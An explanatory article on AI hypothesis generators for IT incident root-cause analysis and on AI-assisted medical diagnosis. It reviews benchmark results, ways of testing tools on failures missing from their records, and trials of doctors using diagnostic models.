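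The researchers tested ARGUS by causing ten faults in a test cluster, once each. Of its 82 queries, 75 succeeded, and it identified the right cause every time, although graders judged two of the ten diagnoses only partly correct. Three of the faults set off the same alert, for too few running copies of a program. In one, the cluster was trying to download a version of the program that didn't exist. In another, the check for whether the program was ready always failed. In the third, a command contained "100M", a size format the software did not accept. A tool that relied only on the alert's name would have given the same answer for all three. ARGUS identified each cause correctly by reading the program's configuration and the cluster's recent events.

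This is good evidence that live data can correct a first impression, but weak evidence about new failures, because in nine of the ten tests ARGUS had a matching runbook and at least one similar past incident. In the tenth, it had notes on the kind of fault the researchers had caused.

Senja and colleagues also showed the reports to six on-call engineers at the company where they developed ARGUS. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, but they distrusted the recommended fixes, one of which had pointed to the wrong online store of program images. The engineers thought ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system but only two to five on routine problems. An engineer who had joined three months earlier said one report explained an unknown subsystem well enough to find the next step, whereas a senior engineer saw little use for the tool on alerts they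 already recognised. These are six people's impressions of a tool made in their own organisation, but they suggest that ARGUS helps most when investigators have few hypotheses of their own.

Some agents divide the work to keep an early suspicion from influencing the whole analysis. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing software problems in autonomous heavy vehicles, in which four language-model analysts work in parallel from a neutral record of the incident. One of them looks for alternative explanations. If the person who reported the problem suggested a cause, a fifth analyst evaluates it separately.

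### Agents that reuse past investigations

SuperDRI, which Microsoft uses for its cloud databases, relies on past incidents much more than ARGUS does. In *SuperDRI*, Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues used language models to turn more than 1,300 incident records from one year into a graph with over 10,000 nodes. Most nodes are problems or actions, such as a diagnostic query. The links record which problem caused another, which action resolved a problem, and which action engineers took next.

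When a new incident arrives, SuperDRI finds the part of the graph that resembles it and picks the next action from there. It then queries current data and uses the result to choose again. If it finds no suitable action, it moves to another part of the graph. Engineers can edit the graph, and their corrections affect the next investigation immediately. Because the agent can join steps from different incidents, it can find a new combination of known problems. A problem that isn't in the graph is harder to find, because no step in the graph leads to it.

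In a later version, described in *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), the system becomes more likely to follow paths that worked before. It scores each finished investigation between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.8, the system divides it by the number of steps and adds the result to the weight of each step. An investigation that scores 0.9 in three steps adds 0.3 to each, while one that scores 0.9 in nine steps adds only 0.1. Short, successful investigations therefore add the most weight to each step, and many of these are probably of familiar failures.

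The chance of following a link depends on the logarithm of 1 plus its weight, which reduces the advantage of links with high weights. In the formula's simplest form, a link with weight 10 is chosen over a link with weight 1 about 78% of the time, compared with 91% if the raw weights were used. The weights can also fade over time. Even so, after 90 investigations the researchers could see what they call "highways" in the graph for common problems such as capacity, connectivity and authentication.

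In a test on 163 incidents, the weights reduced the share of conclusions without supporting evidence from 10.5% to 7.8%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The researchers also examined real investigations that had gone badly and attributed 45% of the failures to gaps in the graph, where the service was new or the type of failure was rare. They warned that as the graph grows, the weights may concentrate too much on the busiest paths.

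Meta's Diviner has a rule that a past incident can suggest a hypothesis or a test, but only evidence from the current incident can support a finding. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the point with a group of incidents in which a service suddenly rejected requests. The cause might be a failure in another service, a traffic test, a configuration change or an incompatible request. Because the next such incident might well have a different cause, it was more useful to reuse the checks that told these causes apart than to assume the same cause. Diviner also indexes symptoms separately from causes, so a search can find incidents that looked the same but had different causes, which adds to the list of suspected causes.

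Anthropic's agent uses its history more simply, by keeping a running log of every resolved incident, with the cause and the fix, and reading it at the start of each new investigation. The company says the agent's first hypothesis therefore starts from what has happened recently. If a pattern comes up often enough, the team adds it to the agent's standing instructions. This favors recent and frequent causes. RCACopilot's formula also favors recent ones, but it has a number that people can adjust, and Anthropic's agent does not. The log can also encourage caution, since one entry is an instruction to look at the data before forming a theory.

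### Causes outside the data

The software company Atlassian has a tool that ranks suspected causes mainly by timing, according to CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software. The tool looks for unusual behaviour in each service, groups events that happened within about five minutes of each other, and follows a map of which service calls which. If the payment service starts failing shortly before the checkout service that depends on it, the payment service ranks higher. The tool uses past data to define normal behaviour and adjusts its ranking based on engineers' verdicts on earlier suggestions, but the description includes no search for similar incidents. A new failure should therefore have about the same chance of ranking high as a familiar one, though the list can still be incomplete.

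The tool can only list services that are on its map as suspects. It ranks events higher when they occur close in time to the symptoms, so a fault that began hours earlier would rank low. It also doesn't yet use records of software releases or changed settings, so it can identify the service that broke but often not the change that caused the failure.

An engineer who discussed ARGUS gave an example of this kind of gap. A scheduled job had failed in real use, and ARGUS correctly reported that the cluster could not download the job's image, the packaged copy of the program it was supposed to run. An automatic clean-up rule in Amazon's image store had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no connection to Amazon's cloud and could not detect the rule. Its diagnosis was accurate but stopped at a symptom, and nothing in the report indicated that the failure had an earlier cause.

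ARGUS lists the queries that failed, but here it had never tried to query Amazon, so it had no failure to report. A stronger language model with the same connections would have had the same gap. Four of the six engineers described failures of this kind, and they wanted access to Amazon's systems more than any other improvement. The incomplete answer still helped one engineer, who went straight to Amazon's console after reading that an image was missing.

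Data can also be missing from a system the agent can query. Records that had expired before anyone looked were the second most common reason that investigations with GraphMind went badly, at 35%. The agent then gets an empty result, which can look like proof that nothing went wrong. Suppose a certificate has expired and the query for certificate errors times out. An agent that treats the lack of results as evidence that there were no certificate errors will remove the true cause from its list and leave the familiar ones.

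Diviner therefore distinguishes a valid query that found nothing from a query that failed. A valid empty result can count against a hypothesis, but only for the system and period the query covered, and a failed query isn't evidence either way. This handles errors in the data an agent asks for, but not the deleted image, which an investigator could have anticipated only by comparing the systems the agent was connected to with all the places where a cause might be. Doctors who use diagnostic software have the same problem when nobody has recorded that a patient has just returned from abroad.

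## Testing a tool on failures missing from its records

A tool that draws on past incidents can score well in a test without recognising any new failures, because most test incidents are repeats. Suppose that 80 of 100 incidents have the same cause and the other 20 are split evenly among ten rarer causes. A program that always names the common cause, without using any evidence, is right 80% of the time. A reader who sees only that score cannot tell this program from a useful one.

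### Two ways to average

Researchers often grade such tools by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For any one cause, precision is the share of the tool's diagnoses of that cause that are correct, and recall is the share of incidents with that cause that the tool diagnoses correctly. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

Micro-F1 applies this calculation to all the incidents pooled together. When every incident has one true cause and the tool names one, each wrong answer counts once against precision and once against recall, so micro-F1 equals the share of correct answers, which is 0.80 for the program above. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each cause, so a cause with two incidents counts as much as a cause with 80. The common cause has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The ten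 others score 0, so macro-F1 is 0.89 divided by 11, or about 0.08.

Suppose a different tool identifies all 20 rare incidents but only 60 of the 80 common ones, and spreads its 20 mistakes evenly over the rare causes. It is also right in 80 cases, so its micro-F1 is 0.80 as well. But its F1 is 0.86 on the common cause and 0.67 on each rare one, which gives it a macro-F1 of 0.68. It isn't the better tool for every job, because in 20 incidents it sends people after a rare cause when the common one is to blame. Those mistakes may be acceptable in an intensive care unit but not when diagnosing a slow printer.

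With only two incidents per cause, macro-F1 is noisy, because a single right answer can raise a cause's score from 0 to 0.67. Neither measure works well for causes that have no label in the records. For such an incident, an answer of "unknown" scores no higher than a confident wrong answer, although "unknown" is much more useful to the investigator.

### How often failures are new

Chen and colleagues studied a year of incidents at Microsoft's email service to design RCACopilot, the tool that shows a language model five similar past incidents. Engineers there give every incident a cause category, such as "HubPortExhaustion". Of 653 incidents, 163 (24.96%) had a new category. If the count covered only that year's records, it is somewhat too high, because a cause last seen the year before would also count as new.

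The remaining incidents were repeats, and they came in bursts. Of the recurring incidents, 93.80% returned within 20 days. A customer's invalid settings caused 11 incidents in 15 days, and a network problem caused 22 in a week. A tool that learns to recognise that network problem gets 22 right answers from learning a single cause.

RCACopilot scored 0.766 on micro-F1 and 0.533 on macro-F1, so it did worse on rare categories than on common ones, but it was still far from behaving like the program that always gives the same answer. GPT-4 without any past incidents scored 0.026 and 0.004. This comparison overstates the value of the records, because the categories are the team's own names and a model that has never seen "DispatcherTaskCancelled" is unlikely to invent it.

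For the same reason, a tool can rarely match the label of a new category. If a quarter of the test incidents had been new, RCACopilot could hardly have scored above 0.75. It scored 0.766, which suggests that the test contained fewer new failures than the year as a whole, or that the researchers accepted near matches. Chen and colleagues used 75% of the incidents for training and 25% for testing, but they don't say whether they split them by date. If they split them at random, the tool's records could have included near-identical incidents from the days after a test incident, which no real investigator could have seen.

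Rare categories can also be serious. The two most severe of the paper's ten examples were an invalid certificate that caused outages, which had occurred three times, and a malicious attack, which had occurred twice. The category that had occurred 27 times was one level less severe. Ten examples that the researchers picked prove little, but they are a reason not to judge a tool by how it handles the most common causes.

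*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 101,308 incidents from more than a thousand services at one of the largest cloud providers. The paper calls the provider CompanyX, though all the researchers work at Microsoft. They scored how closely each new incident resembled its nearest precedent, with 1 as the highest score. Only 18.8% had a highly relevant precedent, scoring above 0.8, and 10.7% were "entirely unique", scoring below 0.2. The remaining 70% or so had a precedent that was only somewhat similar.

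These figures measure how similar the incidents' descriptions were, not whether the incidents had the same cause. Outages with nearly identical reports can have different causes, and an old cause can produce an unfamiliar report. So the 10.7% and the 24.96% don't contradict each other, and neither is the rate of new failures for IT in general.

Zhang and colleagues divided their data by date, using the first 98,308 incidents as records and the last 1,000 as the test. They gave GPT-4 either the twenty most similar past incidents or twenty chosen at random, and scored its answers by how closely they resembled the engineers' text. Compared with no examples, similar incidents improved the scores by 49.7% and random ones by only 5.9%. The gain from random incidents is roughly what to expect when the records hold nothing relevant. The researchers admit that their method has trouble with completely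 new incidents, because it depends on similar incidents having similar causes.

Both studies tested models that are now outdated, GPT-4 or its predecessors, and gave the models no way to investigate further. The recurrence figures are less dated because they depend on how systems fail and how slowly people fix the faults. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fix can take weeks or months to reach customers, and the same fault keeps returning until it does.

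### Models that settle too early

A tool may miss the cause because of its records or because the model reasoned badly from good evidence. To separate the two, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested language models without any records of past incidents. They gave the models the alerts from a single fault and a map of which parts of the system depend on which. Each model had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it spread.

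The researchers tested six models on two systems, one with 152 faults and one with 148. All six models answered in one pass, and five also worked as agents that could look up components and follow the map. The experiment took 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing time. The best model named the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on the smaller system and about 9% on the larger one. Random guessing would have been right in 6% and 0.4% of cases. Working as an agent did not reliably improve accuracy, and it made the smallest models less accurate.

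Riddell and colleagues then read samples of the models' reasoning and sorted what went wrong into 16 kinds of failure, including anchoring. Some are general, such as inventing evidence or getting the order of events wrong. Others are specific to root cause analysis, such as blaming the component that showed the symptom instead of the one that caused it. A few are breakdowns in the process, such as repeating the same steps without making progress.

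GPT-5 then labelled these failures in 3,073 of the records. The four clearest predictors of a wrong answer were anchoring, repetition without progress, an arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to drop a claim despite evidence against it. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower and, in relative terms, at least 45% lower. A fall from 35% to 19% would meet both conditions.

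The link between anchoring and wrong answers is a correlation. A hard incident may make a model both cling to its first idea and get the answer wrong, so preventing anchoring may help less than the figures suggest. The labels also came from an AI judge, although two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the records and the reported agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Every case had exactly one fault, while real outages often have several. The researchers used open models, which anyone can download and run, because they thought companies would want to keep such data in-house. These models ranged from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters and are well behind today's leading models, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date, though the list of failures may stay relevant for longer.

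The models in this experiment may have kept the first cause they came across. The results don't show that they anchored on common causes. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes similar behavior in another agent, which often did not examine all the available files and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected. If the models did the same, the order in which a tool reads its evidence matters as much as the content of its records, and adding rare incidents to the records wouldn't solve the problem.

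Models that gave the correct answer sometimes also cited weak evidence or blamed the wrong component. This happened because they had to give three hypotheses even when they had only one or two good ones, so they filled the remaining places with poorly supported guesses. A list of three shown to an investigator can therefore contain one real suspicion and two such guesses.

### What the public tests measure

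The public tests for these tools differ mainly in what they give the model to work with. *CloudIR-Bench*, from October 2026, draws on 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and gives the models only the symptoms. Its researchers checked 375 answers by hand, 125 from each of three models (GPT-4.1 and two open ones). They found that 99 answers (26.4%) were correct, but only seven of those matched the recorded cause precisely.

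The automatic scores barely reflected this. GPT-4.1 averaged between 79.8 and 82.0 out of 100 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, but people judged 34 of its 125 answers correct. The researchers explain that engineers tend to write causes in the form "A due to B", where A is what users noticed. A model could copy A from the report and get B wrong, and much of its sentence would still match. Of the models' 375 answers, 260 gave a wrong cause and 16 declined to name one for lack of evidence.

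A report of symptoms often doesn't contain enough to identify the cause, so these results are weak evidence about agents that can run queries. Tests that supply logs and measurements are a better guide to those agents. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) has 335 failures from three business systems, with more than 68 GB of data. A model gets a point only if every part of its answer is right. The best model solved 11.34% of the failures in January 2025. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that tracks published scores, lists only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%.

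In June 2026 a successor appeared with 500 cases and a record of how each fault had spread through the system. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models, which found the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases on average. The models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but they could connect it to the symptom by a path that the researchers had verified in only 61.5%. In roughly one case in seven, then, a model named a faulty service without a valid account of how it had caused the symptom.

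*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with smaller, reproducible faults. The best of its 11 models identified the cause in up to 78% of cases on one system and 68% on another. But in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, respectively, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. A model that guesses from symptoms will do well as long as familiar symptoms have familiar causes. To judge how a model would do on a new failure, an investigator should therefore count its unconfirmed correct answers separately, because a new failure may show familiar symptoms with a different cause.

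Scores are lower on *ORCA-Bench*, which Traversal, a vendor of AI for on-call engineers, built with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia University. It has 1,079 tasks on a system of 19 services. The best of five leading models found every cause in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty. According to Traversal, models also named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. The company has an interest in showing that general models fall short, but its figure is close to the one for OpenRCA 2.0.

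The most current scores are for ITBench, which IBM developed and the testing firm Artificial Analysis adapted. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026), a model gets a snapshot of a failing Kubernetes cluster and has to list the components responsible. A model that misses any of them scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so one true cause in a list of four earns 0.25. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%.

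That rule suits an agent that will act on its own answer. It is too strict for a person who wants a list of suspects to check, because ruling out three wrong suggestions beside the right one might take only ten minutes. The rule also partly explains why longer investigations didn't lead to higher scores in the first round. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add side effects of the fault, or the software IBM had used to create it, to their lists. These additions would not have lowered top-k accuracy as long as the true cause stayed near the top.

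How hard these tests are depends on how their designers made the faults. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined the popular data sets of the time and found that in most cases the faulty service also showed the strongest symptom, so a program that simply picks the service with the strongest symptom would do well on them. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited tests that cover 11 subsystems and warn that the method with the best overall accuracy need not be the best on a particular subsystem, just as the method with the best micro-F1 need not be the best on a particular cause.

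The headline scores don't separate new failures from familiar ones. The faults in ITBench, for example, include exhausted quotas, failed software rollouts and broken network connections, which engineers have written about for years. A model that solves these cases is diagnosing familiar faults in an unfamiliar system. That is valuable, and probably what most companies need most of the time, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a cause nobody has described.

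### Faults outside a classifier's list

Engineers who diagnose machinery have a more direct test, called open-set fault diagnosis. They leave some faults out of a classifier's training data and check whether it labels those faults "unknown". The test must measure both the share of new faults that the classifier flags and the share of known faults that it wrongly rejects, because a classifier that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly on the first measure.

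The test result depends heavily on which faults the researchers leave out. If they remove only the largest inner-ring damage from the Case Western Reserve bearing data, the classifier has still been trained on the two smaller sizes in the same place. It may well label the large damage as medium, and a mechanic would replace the same bearing either way. If they remove all inner-ring damage, the test comes closer to showing what a factory needs to know, which is whether the classifier can detect a kind of damage missing from its training data.

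In the 2025 bearing experiment by Xu and colleagues, the cut-off is the distance of the farthest training recording, so it accepts every recording the classifier trained on. But a single unusual or mislabelled recording can push the boundary outwards, and a new fault could then fall inside it. A cut-off that ignored the most distant 1% of the training recordings would reduce this risk but reject about one known fault in a hundred.

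Small error rates like that matter because new faults are rare in a working plant. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of new faults as "unknown" and wrongly flags 5% of known ones. In a test with 500 recordings of each, it flags 475, of which 450, or 95%, are new. In a plant where 20 faults in 1,000 are new, it flags 18 of those and 49 known ones, so only 27% of the flagged faults are new. Mechanics who check the first ten and find that seven are known faults may stop checking, and a report that gives only the 95% would not have prepared them for this.

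### A test that an organisation can run

An organisation can run this kind of test on any hypothesis generator, using its own past incidents. It should leave out whole categories of cause, not individual incidents. If it removes one expired-certificate incident from the records and leaves four others, the tool can still look up the answer. It also has to remove every mention of the category from written procedures, the list of known issues and any standing instructions. A tool like ARGUS draws on runbooks as well as past incidents, so removing only the incidents would not be enough.

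Each of these incidents is worth running twice, once with the category removed from the records and once with it restored. If the tool finds the certificate both times, it doesn't need the precedent. If it finds the certificate only when the records are complete, it depends on having seen the failure before. If it misses the certificate both times, the incident is hard or the tool lacks access to the right data. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one run of each version is too few. Artificial Analysis and IBM ran every task three times.

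The tester should divide the incidents by date, giving the tool only records from before a chosen day and testing it on later incidents in the order they occurred. The evidence for each test incident should include only what was available when the real investigation began, because engineers' later notes often contain the answer. A random division would fail for the email service, where nearly all repeats come within 20 days, because almost every repeat in the test would have a matching incident in the records. The tester should also mark whether each incident was a repeat or the first of its kind when it occurred, and report results for the two groups separately.

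Past incidents may include few cases in which a familiar symptom had an unfamiliar cause, so testers usually need to create some. At Microsoft's email service, an unknown-host error had often meant that a server had run out of ports. A tester could produce the same error in a test system by entering the wrong address for the DNS server. The number of open ports would then be normal, so a tool that checked it would find evidence against the familiar cause. Each of these cases needs to be paired with one that has the same symptom and the usual cause. Otherwise, a tool could do well by always rejecting the usual cause, and it would then waste time on most real incidents.

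A test is more useful if the planted fault isn't in the component that raises the most alerts. If that component is always at fault, a tool can pass without tracing the failure to its source.

The tester should then count "unknown" answers separately. On a new failure, a tool can name the true cause, admit that it doesn't know, or blame a familiar cause. On a familiar failure, "unknown" is a mistake, though one that does little harm. Suppose a tool meets 20 new failures, finds the cause of three, answers "unknown" to eight and blames something familiar in nine. Its accuracy on new failures is 15%, but an investigator should worry more about the 45% of cases in which it blamed the wrong cause. Two tools with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they do this. In *CloudIR-Bench*, the models almost never admitted that they didn't know, which a reader could not have learned from their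 accuracy alone.

When a tool returns "unknown", it should report why, because the result may only mean that a query timed out. On a new failure, a list of the queries it ran and the familiar causes they ruled out is useful even if the tool has no candidate cause.

Published incident reports are harder to use as tests, because a language model may have seen the cause in training. Cloudflare described its outage of 18 November 2025 on the same day, so any model trained since then may know that a file grew too large. Replaying that outage would test the model's memory as much as its diagnosis. For *CloudIR-Bench*, two people independently removed sentences that gave away the cause, then settled their disagreements. This keeps the report from revealing the cause, but a model may still have learned it in training. The paper argues that low scores make memorisation unlikely to explain much of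 its results. That is fair for the models it tested, but the argument weakens as scores rise.

Testers can remove a category of failure, such as expired certificates, from a company's records, but the model may still have read about it in many public documents. The test therefore shows how the tool handles a failure that is new to the company but well known elsewhere. The best material for approximating a failure that is new to the model is private incidents from after its training ended and faults the testers invented. For this reason, 19 of the 59 tasks in ITBench-AA are new and unpublished, although the main score combines them with the public ones.

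A tester can quickly check whether a model remembers an incident by giving it only the title and date, without web access. If the model names the cause, the incident is unsuitable for the test. Changing service names and exact error codes can make an incident harder to recognise, but the clues needed to find the cause must remain. A model may still recognise a famous outage from the overall pattern of events.

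Most organisations will have few new failures to test on, and a small test can make a tool look more accurate than it is. ARGUS identified the right cause in all ten of its trials, but a tool that is right only 74% of the time would do that about once in 20 attempts. If ARGUS also got ten more planted faults right, the same reasoning would rule out accuracy below about 86%. Planting another ten faults may take an engineer a few days, which is better than discovering the tool's weakness during an outage.

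## Where AI tools find causes that people miss

An investigator can only test the causes that come to mind, and few come to mind at once. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) puts the limit of working memory at about four items. A language model can list ten causes in a few seconds, and its training data describes far more causes than any person has encountered. These tools might therefore widen an investigator's search, although some people blame them for narrowing it.

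The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given doctors the same hard cases with and without a tool. Many other studies score only the tool, which is less useful to an investigator because a doctor can ignore the right answer even when the tool lists it.

### One diagnosis lost for every two gained

In the 1990s the tools were programs much like INTERNIST-1, which matched a patient's findings against a stored table of diseases. Researchers mostly tested such programs without users. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, for example, compared the lists of diagnoses that four of them produced for 105 hard cases. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested two of the four, ILIAD and QMR, with 216 faculty doctors, senior residents and fourth-year medical students at three American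 medical centres. Each participant worked through nine hard cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses for each, then consulting one of the programs and revising the list.

The right diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. This small gain is the net result of participants adding the right diagnosis to 232 lists and dropping it from 117. Even the net gain may overstate the program's benefit, because there was no control group and a second look at a case might have improved some lists without any program.

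Students gained more than residents and faculty, presumably because they had fewer ideas of their own. QMR helped more than ILIAD, even though it covered fewer diseases (623 versus 920).

### What a language model added

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with a control group in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They used AMIE, a Google language model with extra training on medical text, and 302 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which an expert reasons from a patient's history to a confirmed diagnosis. Two doctors from a group of twenty American internists read each case, and each wrote a list of three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and reference works, while the other could also use AMIE.

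AMIE alone had the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases. The doctors had it in 33.6% before any help, 44.4% after searching and 51.7% after using AMIE.

The last two figures understate the difference between AMIE and search. Doctors with AMIE added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and lost it in 11, while doctors with search added it in 37 and lost it in 12. These counts imply that accuracy started at about 31% in the AMIE group and 36% in the search group, so it rose by roughly 21 percentage points with AMIE and 8 with search. Doctors with AMIE also lost only about one right diagnosis for every seven they gained, a much better rate than in 1999.

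AMIE helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their lists but hardly helped them rank it first, which they did in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. Their lists also grew, from a median of six diagnoses unaided to seven with search and eight with AMIE, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one. List length does not explain AMIE's lead when working alone, though. When the researchers cut its list to the number of diagnoses the doctor had given, its accuracy was still 59.4%.

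A longer list of possible causes doesn't always cover a wider range. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* tested 2023 models on 104 cases. Each list had between two and three diagnoses that shared a body system with each other, but fewer than two that shared one with the true diagnosis. The models were offering variations on one idea, which was often wrong. An engineer has the same problem when a tool suggests five kinds of memory leak.

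### Why doctors scored lower than their tool

Doctors using AMIE scored about seven points below AMIE alone, so in at least 20 or so cases AMIE could name the right diagnosis but the doctor's final list left it out. McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of the doctors and suggest several reasons. Doctors stayed close to the lists they had written unaided, and the experiment may have encouraged this by having them write those lists first. Their follow-up questions could also lead AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence did not support. And AMIE did not make clear when it was unsure, so it was hard to know when to trust it.

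The first of these is anchoring on the doctor's own opinion rather than on the tool's output. People who worry that investigators will rely too much on a tool should also count the cases where investigators rely on it too little.

The gap was much wider in a randomised trial described by Sánchez, where GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could easily be chance. AMIE may have done better partly because Google's researchers put the case on the screen and had doctors begin with a suggested question, which asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for each. Doctors who choose their own questions may ask only about the diagnosis they already favour.

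### A panel with a challenger

AMIE and the doctors in Google's study read a finished case history. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used 304 cases from the same journal series but initially showed the diagnostician, human or AI, only two or three sentences of each. The diagnostician then asked questions, ordered tests at realistic prices and committed to one diagnosis. A second language model with the full case file answered. If the published case did not mention a test, this model made up a plausible result, because in early trials the answer "not available" had revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong.

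Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks the tests that best distinguish between them, Dr. Stewardship objects to wasteful ones, and Dr. Checklist makes sure the requests are valid. Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.

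The most accurate version, which ran several panels and chose among their answers, was right in 85.5% of cases. Twenty-one doctors worked on only the 56 newest cases and averaged 19.9%, with the best reaching 41%. But all of them were generalists, and the researchers barred them from searching the internet because the answers were online. In Google's study, search alone added about eight points. No doctor used MAI-DxO, so the experiment measured the tool's own accuracy, not how much it would help doctors.

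The study also doesn't show how much Dr. Challenger contributed, because it compared the whole panel with the plain model. The panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average across many models. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest of them, a single panel scored 81.9% against 78.6% for the plain model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The panel did cut the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Stronger models may need the panel less for accuracy, though it can still help them avoid unneeded spending on tests.

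One of those detours involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who showed signs of intoxication. The plain model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison the patient had found inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. Dr. Hypothesis made the difference by keeping the list of possible causes open, before there was a leading diagnosis to challenge.

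### Doctors with a rare-disease tool

Rare diseases are a natural place to look for a benefit, since most doctors have never seen most of them. DeepRare, a system that connects a language model to more than 40 specialised tools and sources, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) reports that it put the right disease first in 57.18% of cases on average, in data covering 2,919 diseases. The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases* reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was right 64.4% of the time, against 54.6% for five physicians with more than ten years' experience. DeepRare's scores are again for the tool alone, not for doctors using it.

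A trial of doctors using such a tool followed in June. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested RaDaR, a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 Chinese hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, and 76 finished. Each doctor diagnosed five real patients with rare diseases from records that the researchers had cut off before the diagnosis or a decisive test appeared. The doctors worked first unaided and then with the assigned help.

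Unaided, both groups got about one case in eight right. The internet group then got 28.0% right and the RaDaR group 49.4%, in about the same time. This large effect is harder to explain by a second look at the case, because both groups had one. When doctors still got a case wrong, they were very sure of their answer 65.9% of the time with RaDaR and 27.1% of the time with the internet. The control group could not use any language model, so the trial shows RaDaR's value over a search engine, not over a general chatbot.

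RaDaR alone included the right diagnosis in its first five suggestions for 66.9% of patients at the hospital that supplied the trial's cases. Part of the gap between that and the doctors' 49.4% probably comes from the scoring, because RaDaR had five attempts while the doctors had to give the correct final diagnosis.

RaDaR's developers also reviewed the records of 113 patients whose rare disease had taken several visits to identify. For each visit, the model listed up to ten diagnoses based on the information available at the time. In 61% of cases, it listed the final diagnosis before any doctor had recorded suspecting it. One patient had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested the right disease at the first visit, and the doctors considered it at the fourth. The mutation was present only in some of the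 patient's tissues, and a biopsy later supported the diagnosis. The 61% figure doesn't account for the time doctors would have spent on the other diagnoses it listed.

### Cases chosen as puzzles

These studies have three possible weaknesses. The published cases were chosen for being unusual, somebody has already picked out the relevant findings, and the model's training data may have included the answers.

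Memorization is the easiest of these explanations to check. McDuff and colleagues found that AMIE scored 55.4% on 56 cases that did not overlap with the model's training text, only slightly below its overall 59.1%. Nori and colleagues set aside their 56 newest cases until their system was finished, and it did about as well on them as on the rest, although the journal had published most of them after the models' training ended. RaDaR's trial used private hospital records. Memorization may have inflated some scores, but it cannot account for most of the benefit.

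Selecting the relevant findings matters more. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a program to extract standard symptom terms from 4,306 hospital records. Most of these terms were not among the known signs of the patient's disease. Among patients with more than four relevant symptoms, Exomiser, a traditional rare-disease program, had the correct diagnosis in its top five for 13.4%. That figure rose to 42.7% when the researchers removed every irrelevant symptom. They could do this only because they knew the diagnosis, so a list of only relevant symptoms already contains part of the answer.

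Language models, by contrast, do worse with lists of extracted symptoms, because the lists leave out information the models can use. Yang and colleagues' model, RareSeek-R1, ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases when it read the full notes and in 19.2% when it had only the extracted symptoms. DeepRare also depends on extracted symptoms, and it scored almost 35 points below RaDaR on one hospital's records. RaDaR's developers ran that test and could not reproduce two of DeepRare's components. Full notes are a more realistic test, but they are also partly selected, because they record what a doctor thought to ask.

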